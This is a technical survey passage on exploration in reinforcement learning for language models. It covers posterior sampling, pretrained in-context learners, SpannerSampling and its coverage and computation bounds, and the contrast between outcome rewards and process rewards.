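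In long tasks, evidence can correct a prior that gives the truth some probability. Liu and Li prove that the reciprocal of the learner's probability for the truth stays constant on average as the learner gathers data, so this probability has at most a 10 percent chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. This guarantee does not hold if the prior excludes the truth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how posterior sampling then behaves with two actions. In some cases chance determines which action it settles on, in others it never settles, and its regret can persist indefinitely.

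A learner can estimate the prior from earlier tasks, but the guarantees require many of them. To keep the loss below 1 over 10 rounds, the formula requires TV = 0.005. For six independent actions that either succeed or fail, the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues then requires about 1.4 million earlier tasks, ignoring a logarithm and a constant that depends on the prior. But in their simulation, with six correlated actions and 10 rounds per task, 5,000 exploratory tasks were enough for the learned prior to compete with the true one. When the learner estimated only the average rewards and ignored the correlations, its performance levelled off well below that.

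### Networks pretrained to sample from a belief

For complicated tasks, maintaining the belief exactly takes too much computation. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lee, Xie and colleagues train a network to avoid this computation. They draw many tasks, record some interactions in each, and label each record with the best action for that task. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict the label from the record. In a new task, it starts with an empty record, samples an action from its prediction, adds the outcome to the record and repeats. Researchers call this method in-context reinforcement learning because the network's weights do not change during the new task.

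The best possible prediction of the label gives each action its probability of being best, given the record. Posterior sampling draws its actions from this same distribution, so *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained network as implicitly forming a belief, drawing a task from it and following that task's best policy.

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under two main assumptions, that the network reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly and that the recorded actions depend only on what the data collector had seen, not on hidden knowledge of the task. For tasks with many steps, the theorem also requires the network to be modified to see its own earlier choices in the episode. The network can then have a better regret bound than the algorithm that produced its data. For example, if rewards are linear in 10 features and there are 1,000 actions, posterior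 sampling that ignores the features has a bound of order √(1,000 · T), about 32√T, while a network pretrained on its records has one of order 10√T.

The guarantee also depends on how well pretraining covers the test tasks. For Markov decision processes, the regret bound contains a factor equal to the largest ratio of a task's probability at test time to its probability in pretraining. If the learner always faces one task that made up 1/87 of pretraining, the factor is 87. In one experiment, the network had to find a hidden goal in a 10-by-10 room, and the test goals never appeared in pretraining. The factor is then infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing, yet the network collected an average reward of 61.5 per episode when given records of random play that averaged 1.1. Its success depends on generalisation between tasks, which the theory does not describe.

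Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace exact fitting with a finite number n of pretraining records. They prove that a transformer can approximate posterior sampling on linear bandits with a number of layers of order √T, and that the trained network's total reward differs from that of posterior sampling by at most about

T² · √(R · log N / n),

plus an error for what the network cannot represent. Here N measures the richness of the class of networks, and R measures how far the data collector's behaviour is from posterior sampling. R is an average of a product of probability ratios over all T rounds, so it can grow exponentially. If the collector picks between two actions at random and posterior sampling almost always knows which to take, R approaches 2^20 after 20 rounds, and the required number of records grows in proportion. Training the network to copy the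 collector makes R equal to 1, but then the network cannot be expected to outperform the collector. Pretraining on best-action labels can therefore move the cost of exploration into the pretraining data without removing it.

Whether trained networks are posterior samplers is now in dispute. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests DPT and two variants on three kinds of bandit problem. A posterior sampler's action probabilities should stay the same when its record is reordered, or when individual rewards change but each action's count and total do not. All three networks failed this test in every setting. A second test simulates future outcomes from a network's own predictions. The network's average action probabilities afterwards should equal its present ones, because a learner can't expect its belief to move in a known direction. The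 two variants, which predict rewards as well as actions, failed this test in almost every setting. Removing the network's sensitivity to order did not remove the other failures.

The second test is less fair to the variant that learns to predict the best action together with its reward. An action's expected reward, given that it is best, is higher than the reward a learner should expect on trying it, so even a perfectly trained network would predict rewards that are too high and fail the test. This objection does not apply to the other variant, which predicts the next action and reward in records of posterior sampling, but that variant still failed all but two of its tests.

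These results rule out exact equivalence but are weaker evidence about regret. With 5,000 samples per test, a small discrepancy can produce a tiny p-value, and records sorted by reward are unlike any the networks were trained on. Lin and colleagues require the network to be close to posterior sampling only on average, over the records that posterior sampling would produce. In the Gaussian bandits that Chen and colleagues tested, the second variant's regret closely followed that of posterior sampling even though it failed both tests.

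## Whether one algorithm can save both feedback and computation

Classical exploration theory and the coverage lower bounds are consistent because they concern different quantities and rest on different assumptions. XPO can learn a softmax-linear policy from about d²/ε² reward queries whatever the coverage coefficient C, assuming that the learner can find the policy that minimises its training objective. Theorem 2.1 shows that any algorithm that does not score a large share of all possible answers needs about C sampling queries, assuming that the learner has to draw an answer to find out its features.

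In the hidden-answer problem from the proof of Theorem 2.1, XPO needs hardly any feedback but may need a lot of computation. Once XPO has seen the default answer, its bonus favours the policy that gives that answer the least probability. This policy is the penalised optimum, which almost always produces the rewarded answer y* when C = 87 and β = 0.1. But to compute the bonus for a weight vector θ, the learner needs the normalising constant, which is the average of exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β) over the base policy's answers. Only y* has non-zero features, so the constant depends on θ only through y*. A learner that estimates the constant by sampling needs about C draws to find y*, and until then its estimated objective is the same for every θ.

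### Why the data-efficient methods are hard to run

In each round, optimistic algorithms such as GOLF and XPO have to solve a hard search problem to find the most promising candidate that fits the data. Foster and colleagues point out that earlier methods for language models either list every possible answer or minimise a non-convex objective such as XPO's, and that no one has a polynomial-time method for minimising such an objective, even when there are few possible answers.

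For some problems, probably no algorithm can save both feedback and computation. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied decision processes with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions and optimal values that are linear in known features. A learner with unlimited computing power can solve these with a polynomial number of queries, but no randomised algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless NP = RP, meaning that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

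A year later, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the length of the task. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved but widely believed conjecture that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of conditions. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. By contrast, linear regression, the supervised counterpart of the learning problem, needs neither many examples nor much computation.

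*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows that using supervised learning as a subroutine does not, in general, make reinforcement learning computationally efficient in block MDPs, where each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state, as in the combination lock seen through a camera. The paper constructs a family of block MDPs in which visiting all the hidden states takes more computation than solving the corresponding regression problem. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can find a good policy in block MDPs in general, even if solving that regression problem takes no computation. Both results assume that learning parities with noise is hard, an assumption also used in cryptography. In that problem, the learner must recover a hidden subset of bits from random strings, each labelled with the parity of that subset and sometimes mislabelled.

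One algorithm can save both feedback and computation under stronger assumptions, at least when transitions are deterministic. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for problems in which the value of every policy, not just the best one, is linear in the features. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) does the same under Bellman completeness. Its algorithm relies on a barycentric spanner, a small set of feature vectors that can be combined linearly, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to produce all the others. Data on the spanner are therefore enough to estimate values for every feature vector.

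Spanners have also made large one-step problems practical. SpannerIGW, an algorithm in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), explores over an approximate spanner and leaves the fitting to an ordinary regression method. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(poly(d) · T), and the experiments use from thousands to millions of actions. A language model has far too many possible answers for a learner to find a spanner by searching them all.

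### How SpannerSampling works

SpannerSampling, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, builds its spanner only from answers that the base policy actually produces. It begins with a spanner phase:

1. For each new prompt x, draw a pair of answers y and y′ from the base policy and compute the difference of their features, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).
2. If the width of this difference, given the pairs collected so far, is above a threshold ν, request the rewards of both answers, store the pair and go on to the next prompt. Otherwise discard the pair and draw another, up to T_span pairs per prompt.

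An exploration phase of T_exp rounds follows:

3. Fit the weights θ by least squares to all the reward differences collected so far.
4. Define a truncated score for any pair of answers, equal to the predicted reward difference if the pair's width is at most ν and to zero otherwise.
5. Take a new prompt, draw a comparison answer y′ from the base policy and request its reward.
6. Draw a second answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(score/β), using rejection sampling. Request its reward and store the pair.

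Like DPO, the algorithm works with differences so that the unknown constant for each prompt cancels. At the end, it returns one of the T_exp exploration policies, chosen at random.

In the spanner phase, the learner sends the judge only the pairs that pass a test. By the determinant argument for linear problems, at most about d/ν² pairs can pass. The threshold is ν = β/(R_max√d), up to a constant and a logarithm, so the limit is about d²R_max²/β². This limit does not depend on T_span, so the learner can draw more pairs per prompt without raising the limit on how many go to the judge.

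The spanner misses less when T_span is larger. If T_span pairs in a row fail the test, then with high probability the base policy produces an uncovered pair at most about 1/T_span of the time. The penalised optimum is at most C times as likely as the base policy to produce any given answer, so it produces uncovered answers at most about C/T_span of the time. When coverage is poor, the learner therefore needs more draws rather than more feedback.

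The network cannot sample directly from the distribution in step 6, but the learner can use rejection sampling, which needs only draws from the base policy. The learner first averages exp(score/β) over a batch of draws to estimate the normalising constant Z. It then draws more answers one at a time, accepting each with probability exp(score/β)/(Z · M), until it accepts one. The accepted answer has the right distribution if M is at least the largest ratio between the desired probabilities and the base policy's. Accepting an answer takes about M draws on average.

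### Why truncation keeps the cost near C

Without step 4, M could be far larger than C. In the running example with β = 0.1, suppose an early fit predicts a reward of 1 for one incorrect path and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the base policy takes that path once in 100,000 tries. The resulting policy takes it about 18,000 times as often as the base policy, so the learner would need about 18,000 draws for each accepted answer, although C is 87. Such errors are likely on rare answers, because the learner has little data on them.

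Truncation prevents this. When a pair's width is at most ν, the error in its predicted reward difference is at most ν times the overall error of the fit, which equals β by the choice of ν. The exponent score/β is then off by at most 1, so the answer's weight is wrong by at most a factor of e. The normalising constant can also be too small by a factor of e, and by a further factor of 2 because truncation removes some answers from it. When the width is above ν, the score is zero, which treats y as exactly as good as the comparison answer y′. The penalised optimum's ratio to the base policy is at most C at y′ too, so uncovered answers cannot raise the ratio further. Lemma F.6 combines these factors into a bound of 2e²C, about 15 times C, for any fitted θ. In the running example, the bound is about 1,300.

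The bound holds for a comparison answer y′ only if at least half of the penalised optimum's answers are covered relative to y′. The spanner phase ensures this for most prompts and comparison answers, and the analysis counts the exceptions toward the final error.

### The guarantee in numbers

Theorem 3.1 of Foster and colleagues states that SpannerSampling comes within ε of the best penalised score, on average over its random choice of policy, with about

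(R_max²/β) · d²/min{ε, β}

reward queries and about

C · (R_max²/β²) · (number of reward queries)²

sampling queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. C does not appear in the first formula, and the second is proportional to it.

For ε below β, the number of reward queries grows as 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² for XPO. Fewer queries are enough because, under the KL penalty, a small error in the fitted rewards causes a shortfall of only about the square of that error divided by β. For ε above β, XPO needs fewer queries, because the spanner must be accurate to within β even when a larger shortfall is acceptable.

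The table uses 10 features, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.05. XPO's figures assume that the learner receives scores, which removes the exponential factor that preferences introduce.

| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the penalty, β | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| C | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| Reward queries, passive exploration (at least) | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| Reward queries, XPO | 40,000 | 40,000 |
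| Reward queries, SpannerSampling | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Sampling queries, SpannerSampling | 3.5 × 10^12 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

The 20-step task doesn't need a clever algorithm, since passive exploration finds the answer with little feedback or computation. In the 100-step task, SpannerSampling cuts the feedback by a factor of about 20,000, but its guarantee requires 7.7 × 10^23 draws, which no computer could make. That number is C multiplied by about 10^14, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor can shrink.

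The spanner phase uses nearly all of the draws. In the 20-step column, the theorem's settings for that phase are 2 million prompts with 1.7 million pairs each, while the exploration phase needs only about 1.7 million draws in total. The constants in the paper's pseudocode are also large, and with them a single exploratory answer in the 20-step task can take about 465,000 draws instead of 87.

The learner must also know C, or an upper bound on it, to set M and T_span. The cap exp(R_max/β) always works, but at β = 0.1 it replaces 87 with 22,026.

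The returned policy still needs about C draws from the base policy for each answer, because the learner has never trained a network to produce such answers directly. Guiding the draws token by token with a reward model might avoid discarding so many, but *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* identifies only one setting where this avoids computation exponential in the length of the answer. In that setting, the reward model must have a small Bellman error, meaning that its value for a partial answer closely matches its values for the possible continuations, whereas SpannerSampling fits a model of finished answers only.

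The upper and lower bounds are also hard to apply to the same problem. Theorem 2.1 makes C unavoidable only when there are many features, and the number of reward queries grows with the square of that number. For the 100-step task, the lower bound reaches C with 125,000 features. SpannerSampling's guarantee is then about 4 × 10^13 reward queries, some 400 times more than Best-of-N would use on a single prompt. With β = 0.01, a million features and C = 10^20, SpannerSampling uses about 200,000 times less feedback than Best-of-N, but it still needs 10^16 reward queries. The two theorems therefore settle how feedback and computation scale. In problems with few features, where SpannerSampling needs a practical number of reward queries, Theorem 2.1 does not rule out a method that needs far fewer draws.

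### Exploring only with policies from the class

SpannerSampling scores answers that no single softmax-linear policy would produce. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it draws every answer that it submits for reward from some policy π_θ in its own class. Theorem 4.1 concerns these algorithms. Under the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper algorithm can both

- use a number of reward queries polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, and
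- run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

This holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the class and there is only one prompt. With rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most exp(1/β), so SpannerSampling meets both conditions.

The proof turns a hard logic problem, Max-k-DNF, into a learning problem. An instance of Max-k-DNF has d true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause requires particular values for at most k of the variables, for example that the first is true and the fourth is false. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

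In the learning problem, the possible answers are the clauses plus a null answer with zero features and zero reward. A clause's features are +1/k for each variable it contains unnegated, −1/k for each it contains negated, and zero elsewhere. The weights θ lie between −1 and 1, so their signs describe an assignment. The reward is linear in the features, with the best assignment as its weights. The base policy gives the clauses a total probability of exp(−1/β), which is about one in 485 million at β = 0.05.

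If θ satisfies a clause fully, the factor exp(⟨θ, φ⟩/β) equals exp(1/β) and exactly cancels the small base probability. With β = 0.02 and five variables per clause, the factor is at least 22,000 times smaller if θ gets even one of the clause's variables wrong. The probability that π_θ produces any clause at all is therefore roughly the share of clauses that the signs of θ satisfy.

Now suppose that someone has an efficient proper learner and wants to solve the logic problem with it. They cannot compute the true rewards, since these depend on the best assignment, so they give the learner a reward of zero every time. This is correct whenever the learner draws the null answer. There are two possibilities:

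- Some policy that the learner explores with has a real chance of producing a clause. The signs of its weights then satisfy a fair share of the clauses.
- No such policy appears. The learner then probably sees only null answers, so the zeros are correct and its final policy must be close to the best one. The signs of the final weights satisfy many clauses.

Either way, the logic problem has an approximate solution, within a factor of about 16 times the number of reward queries. If that number is polynomial, this contradicts the hypothesis, under which no approximation this good can be found in the time available. The argument doesn't rule out a learner that uses exponentially many reward queries, because the approximation is then too loose to contradict the hypothesis.

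The final policy does not have to belong to the class. Foster and colleagues show that imitation learning can convert a policy outside the class into one inside it, in time polynomial in the number of possible answers. This is fast enough for the proof, where the possible answers are a list of clauses, but it does not give an efficient way to convert SpannerSampling's output into a language model.

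On this problem, SpannerSampling draws from the base policy until clauses appear, then submits those whose features are new. The base policy belongs to the class, so drawing from it is proper. But a proper learner has to submit its draws as they come, which at β = 0.05 means about 485 million reward queries before the first clause. The theorem does not apply to SpannerSampling because the algorithm examines its draws before choosing which to submit.

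This limits what an exploration bonus can do. A method that finds its next policy by minimising a loss over the class, and then scores answers drawn from that policy, is proper whatever terms the loss contains. XPO is such a method, so no polynomial-time procedure can carry it out on softmax-linear policies in general. This answers a question raised in the XPO paper. Online DPO has no bonus and each of its rounds runs in polynomial time, but it needs more feedback when coverage is poor. The theorem also holds when the learner sees the log-probability of each answer, a case left open for Theorem 2.1.

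The result has to be reconciled with *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which proves that a learner in reinforcement learning from human feedback can skip confidence bounds, sample from the policy that looks best on current estimates, and still have regret that grows only as log T. The proof relies on the KL penalty to keep every candidate policy within a bounded ratio of the reference policy, but the bound, exp(R_max/β), can be enormous when β is small. This learner is proper, so if it runs in polynomial time on softmax-linear policies, Theorem 4.1 implies that its guarantee must include a factor that grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/β. Greedy sampling is a good choice when the penalty is heavy, but then the learner can't move far from the reference policy.

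Theorem 4.1 is a worst-case result about features that encode a logic problem, and no one has shown that a language model's features resemble these. It also applies only to this class of policies. A loss that leads to policies of a different form might allow efficient exploration, and Foster and colleagues list finding one as an open problem.

### Beyond frozen features

Freezing all but the last layer makes the analysis possible, but practitioners usually train the whole network. Foster and colleagues call the extension to nonlinear models perhaps the most important question they leave open. They expect their results to carry over to classes with a small eluder dimension, which replaces the number of features d. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of answers in which, for each answer, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier answers but disagree on this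 one. It is about d for linear functions, but in the one-leaf tree it is as large as the number of leaves, and no one has a useful bound for transformers.

Theoretical progress has mostly been limited to such classes. An appendix to *Frozen Policy Iteration* extends its method to value functions with a bounded eluder dimension, again with deterministic transitions. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses a related measure, the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies a similar test to the errors candidate value functions make between one step and the next.

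Experimental work has used the idea of a spanner without its guarantee. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes RepExp, which uses the network's hidden states as features and measures an answer's novelty by its width given the answers already chosen. This is essentially the test in step 2. The paper uses this measure both to select among answers from a fixed model and as a bonus during training, and reports significant gains. But hidden states change as the network trains, so a direction the learner has covered may not stay covered.

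Measuring novelty also takes computation. *ExTra* (2026) adds exploration to GRPO, a widely used training method that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. Regenerating answers from stored beginnings added 127 seconds to each training step. Rewarding novelty measured with embeddings (numerical summaries of each answer's meaning) raised the overhead to 328 seconds. Comparing short word sequences instead reduced it to 164 seconds, but the trained model then solved noticeably fewer problems within 16 attempts. A faster measure of novelty may therefore fail to capture the differences that matter, as would a spanner built on poor features.

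*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) steers a model by altering its internal activations, and compares steering during training, as a form of exploration, with steering the finished model. On mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO averaged 25.5 percent over eight attempts, and one trained with both GRPO and steering averaged 30.3 percent. Steering the finished GRPO model raised its score only to 25.8 percent. These results do not conflict with the advantage that Foster and colleagues prove for extra computation at inference time, because SpannerSampling also uses its extra draws to decide which answers to learn from. They also do not test Theorem 4.1, because the steered network that produces the answers may not match any setting of the weights being trained.

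## Whether whole answers or single steps must be covered

SpannerSampling needs few reward queries, but the number of draws it takes from the base policy still grows in proportion to C, the coverage coefficient for whole answers. In the running example, the token-level coefficient is 1.25 at any length, so a learner that could get each step right before starting the next would need 1.25 draws per step on average. The 20-step task would then take about 25 single-step draws instead of 87 whole answers, and the 100-step task would take 125 instead of about 5 billion. Whether a learner can work this way depends on its feedback and on what it can do with a partial answer.

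### The base model as a ceiling

When only finished answers are rewarded, the base model can limit what further training achieves, as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) show in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Their model generates answers of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, and only its last-layer weights w are trainable. The probability of each candidate for the next token is proportional to exp(⟨w, φ⟩), where the features φ describe the prompt, the tokens so far and the candidate. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.

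The margin assumption is that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other token, at every step of the correct answer. The features have length at most 1. The condition applies only after a correct beginning, so the weights do not have to rank whole answers. Under this assumption, a supervised learner that sees the correct answer after each attempt makes only about 1/γ² mistakes in total, up to logarithmic factors, however long the answers are.

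A learner with outcome rewards must first find the correct answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure how hard this is with the likelihood quantile Q(ε). The base model gives the correct answer with probability at least Q(ε) on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, and the base model picks the correct action at each step with probability 0.8 on 95 percent of prompts and 0.5 on the rest. Then Q(0.1) is 0.0115, because the learner can fail on all the hard prompts and still meet its target, but Q(0.01) is one in 1,048,576. C, the inverse of the probability of the correct answer, averages about 52,000 over prompts, and this average doesn't show the difference between the two targets.

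Their first algorithm draws each training answer from an equal mixture of the base model and uniform play, and updates only on correct answers. It needs about

min{1/Q(ε), A^H} / (γ²ε)

reward queries to bring the error down to ε. A second algorithm spends its queries better. It tries the current policy first, and only when that answer is wrong does it draw up to m = min{1/Q(ε), A^H} answers from the mixture. Its total is about

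(m + 1/ε) / γ².

The learner saves queries by searching only after mistakes. Training takes about 1/(γ²ε) prompts, most of which need a single query. On the prompts that the base model covers, each search has a constant chance of finding the correct answer, so the learner makes about 1/γ² mistakes before it has learned. The uncovered prompts are a fraction ε of the total and add about 1/γ² more mistakes. In the example, reaching an error of 10 percent takes about 97/γ² queries, and reaching 1 percent takes about a million/γ².

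No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Theorem 10 constructs a base model whose likelihood quantile equals a chosen α down to some error level and A^−H below it. For γ below 1/H, any learner then needs at least about 1/(γ²Q(ε)) reward queries, even if it has access to the base model and chooses queries adaptively. Queries to a learned reward model also count, so training one does not avoid the bound. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that raising the quantile above A^−H can take as many labelled examples as reaching error ε directly, so better pretraining is not a general remedy either.

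A simulation of the effect used answers of 128 tokens, a vocabulary of 32 and prompts in 32 groups. After pretraining, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 10^−12 on four of the groups. Policy gradient training then used 4,000 batches of 1,024 prompts, or about 128,000 answers per group. At the starting probability, the chance of sampling a single correct answer for a given one of these four groups during all of training is below one in seven million. With outcome rewards, the probability of the correct answer in the four groups stayed effectively zero, and the overall error levelled off.

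### Why structure in the reward makes a difference

XPO's guarantee of about d²/ε² reward queries has no coverage term, but it does not contradict Theorem 10 because the two results make different assumptions about the reward. For softmax-linear policies, XPO's guarantee requires the difference in reward between two whole answers to be linear in the difference between their features. The margin assumption in Theorem 10 makes only the choice of the next token linear, so the reward can still be 1 for one exact sequence and 0 for everything else.

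In the 20-step task, a reward given only for the exact path is not linear in features that record the action at each step. Under a linear reward, changing the first action changes the reward by the same amount whatever the other 19 actions are. This holds when the reward is the share of correct actions, and 21 reward queries are then enough to determine the weights. But when only the exact path earns a reward, changing the first action matters only if the other 19 are all correct. Making this reward linear would take one feature per path, as in the one-leaf tree, which makes the guarantee useless.

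Theorem 10 also differs from the lower bound of Foster and his co-authors in what makes the problem hard. In their hidden-answer problem, the features of the rewarded answer would identify it, but the learner has to draw that answer to see them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's learner can know the feature map and still lack the feedback needed to identify the right weights.

Learning from outcome rewards can require many episodes even when answers are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two steps and known transitions, where the reward is a generalised linear function, meaning a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of d features. A learner needs about d²/ε² episodes if it observes the reward for each step, but a number exponential in d if it observes only the total.

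The rewards for individual steps can give a learner information that their total does not. Suppose the learner chooses a unit vector a in d dimensions, and let z be the inner product of a with a hidden unit vector θ*. The reward is (1 + z)/4 + max(0, z − ½)/2 for the first step and (1 − z)/4 for the second. The learner can calculate z from the second reward alone, and measuring z in d linearly independent directions determines θ*. The total is ½ + max(0, z − ½)/2, which stays at exactly ½ until a lies within 60 degrees of θ*. In 200 dimensions, a random direction comes that close with probability at most e^−25, or about one in 72 billion.

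Chen and colleagues also prove that if the environment has low coverability C_cov, a learner with outcome rewards needs only about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes. Here d measures the richness of the learner's function classes, which must satisfy realizability and Bellman completeness. Their algorithm jointly chooses the most optimistic reward model and value function that fit the data. Fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong reward model may keep the learner in a region where it never collects the data that would correct it. The bound can still be very large for language models, because coverability in a tree of tokens can be as large as the number of answers.

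### Checking each step

Process rewards address this limit directly. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a judge that accepts a partial answer exactly when it is the beginning of the correct answer. Their learner first draws a whole answer from its current policy. If the judge rejects it, the learner builds an answer one token at a time. At each position, it draws candidate tokens from a mixture of the base model and a uniform distribution over tokens, and submits them in turn until the judge accepts one or it runs out of tries. It then moves to the next position.

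What matters now is the token-level likelihood quantile, Q_TL(ε). It uses the base model's probability of the correct next token at the worst step of the answer, and again leaves out a fraction ε of prompts. Theorem 6 states that the learner reaches error ε with about

(H · min{1/Q_TL(ε), A} + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries. Even with a useless base model, this is at most (H · A + 1/ε)/γ², whereas outcome rewards can require about A^H/γ². The exponent becomes a factor because, as in the combination lock with visible dead ends, a wrong token costs the learner only one more try.

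The table continues the example in which 5 percent of prompts get no help from the base model. It gives the number of reward queries in multiples of 1/γ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Length and target error | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 10 percent | 97 | 35 |
| 20 steps, 1 percent | 1.05 million | 140 |
| 100 steps, 10 percent | 4.9 billion | 135 |
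| 100 steps, 1 percent | 1.3 × 10^30 | 300 |

A good base model still matters when the vocabulary is large. For an answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the worst case is 50 million/γ² queries. If the base model gives the correct token a probability of at least 0.01 at every step, the number falls to about 100,000/γ².

In the simulation, process rewards raised the probability of the correct answer on the four groups where outcome rewards had no effect. Their theoretical advantage over supervised learning depends on the learning rate used in pretraining. With a constant learning rate, supervised pretraining needs about H/(γ²ε) labelled examples to reach error ε, and under an extra condition on the features, process rewards allow it to stop after 1/(γ²ε). But with an adaptive learning rate, supervised pretraining reaches the same error from about 1/(γ²ε) examples without process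 rewards.

The assumed judge is also stronger than most real ones. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but the theorem's judge also rejects valid steps that do not lead to the answer. The assumption of a unique answer excludes the many problems that have several correct solutions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently.

### Returning to a partial answer

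A learner may also gain from access to the generator without any feedback on steps. Rege distinguishes which partial answers the learner can ask about from what it gets back. As Rege's lower bound showed earlier, a learner whose every query starts a fresh answer learns nothing about the parts of the tree that its samples miss. Theorem 1 extends this to all interfaces that only allow such queries. None gives more information than an interface that returns a sampled answer with the full next-token distribution at each point along it. Log-probabilities and lists of likely tokens are only summaries of this output.

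In Rege's hidden-path problem, where the base model is uniform everywhere off the correct path, a learner that can return to earlier partial answers and extend them a token at a time recovers the path as follows:

1. Start from the empty answer and draw the next token many times.
2. Take the most frequent token and append it.
3. Repeat from the longer partial answer until all H tokens are in place.

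Theorem 4 sets the number of draws per step at (2/Δ²) · log(H(A − 1)/δ), where Δ is the difference between the probabilities of a right and a wrong token and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With A and Δ fixed, the total grows as H log H. For two actions, probability 0.8 on the right one and δ = 0.05, the total is 680 single-token draws for 20 steps and 4,300 for 100. For a learner that cannot return to partial answers, the earlier lower bound was 23 whole answers (460 tokens) for 20 steps and 1.3 billion whole answers for 100. A learner therefore needs to return to partial answers on long tasks, though doing so helps little on short ones.

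What the learner receives at a chosen point also matters. Rege constructs a family of models that all have the same most probable token everywhere but differ in which other token is slightly raised. A learner that sees only the top token cannot tell these models apart, while one that sees samples or full scores can. A learner that can ask for the probability of any complete answer can find the hidden path without samples, since A · H such scores are enough, or 200 for the 100-step task. Anyone who can run an open-weight model has this kind of access.

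The hidden-path problem is favourable in that the base model's most probable token is always the right one, so the learner can recover the path from the model's preferences without any reward. In the earlier variant where the base policy gives the right action a probability of 0.40 at four of the 20 steps, the same procedure would return a wrong path. Access to partial answers reveals the model's preferences, but the learner still needs the reward to tell whether they are right.

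Rege does include a reward in a version with the KL-penalised objective J_β. One difficult prompt has a target answer that consists of a known opening of D tokens, a hidden middle part of L tokens and a final token that depends on a hidden bit. Only the complete target earns a reward, which is set so that the optimal policy under J_β produces the target 80 percent of the time. The base model assigns slightly higher probability to the correct tokens until the last one, where it assigns both options equal probability. Theorem 8 gives an algorithm that follows the known opening, recovers the middle by repeated sampling and uses a single reward query to find the last token. Together, these steps identify the optimal policy exactly.

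With D = 79, L = 20, two actions and probability 0.8 on the right one, the algorithm uses about 780 draws of a single token. Theorem 9 covers learners that must start every draw from the beginning. Their chance of a near-optimal score is at most about the number of draws times 0.8^79, plus a small allowance for guessing the target outright. To succeed two times in three with a few reward queries, they need about 30 million draws. The reward, the penalty and the class of policies are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the learner may use the generator.

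### Replacing the coverage coefficient with its token-level version

Foster and colleagues combine returning to partial answers with learning from outcome rewards. Their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, MTSS, needs a number of reward queries polynomial in the number of features d, the length H, the accuracy and other quantities. The number of single-token draws is polynomial in the token-level coverage coefficient and the number of reward queries, and neither bound includes C.

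The result depends on the form of the target policy. The penalised optimum must choose each token according to

π_h(a | prefix) ∝ π_ref(a | prefix) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(prefix, a)⟩/β),

with one list of weights θ_h per step. Any penalised optimum has this shape if ⟨θ_h, φ_h⟩ is replaced with the token's penalised value, which is the reward it leads to under the best continuation, less the penalties for that continuation. The condition is that these values are linear in the features of the current step, up to a shift that is the same for every token.

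A linear reward does not guarantee that a policy in the token-by-token form can match the best policy over whole answers. Foster and his co-authors give a counterexample with two steps, two tokens, a uniform base policy and β = 1. The first-step features are identical for both tokens. At the second step, one feature marks the answer "2, then 1" and another marks the other three answers. The reward is linear and gives about 4.1 more to "2, then 1", and the best penalised policy over whole answers gives that answer 95 percent of the time. The first token is valuable only because of what can follow it, which the first-step features don't capture. A policy in the token-by-token form therefore can't prefer either token at the first step, so it gives "2, then 1" at most half the time.

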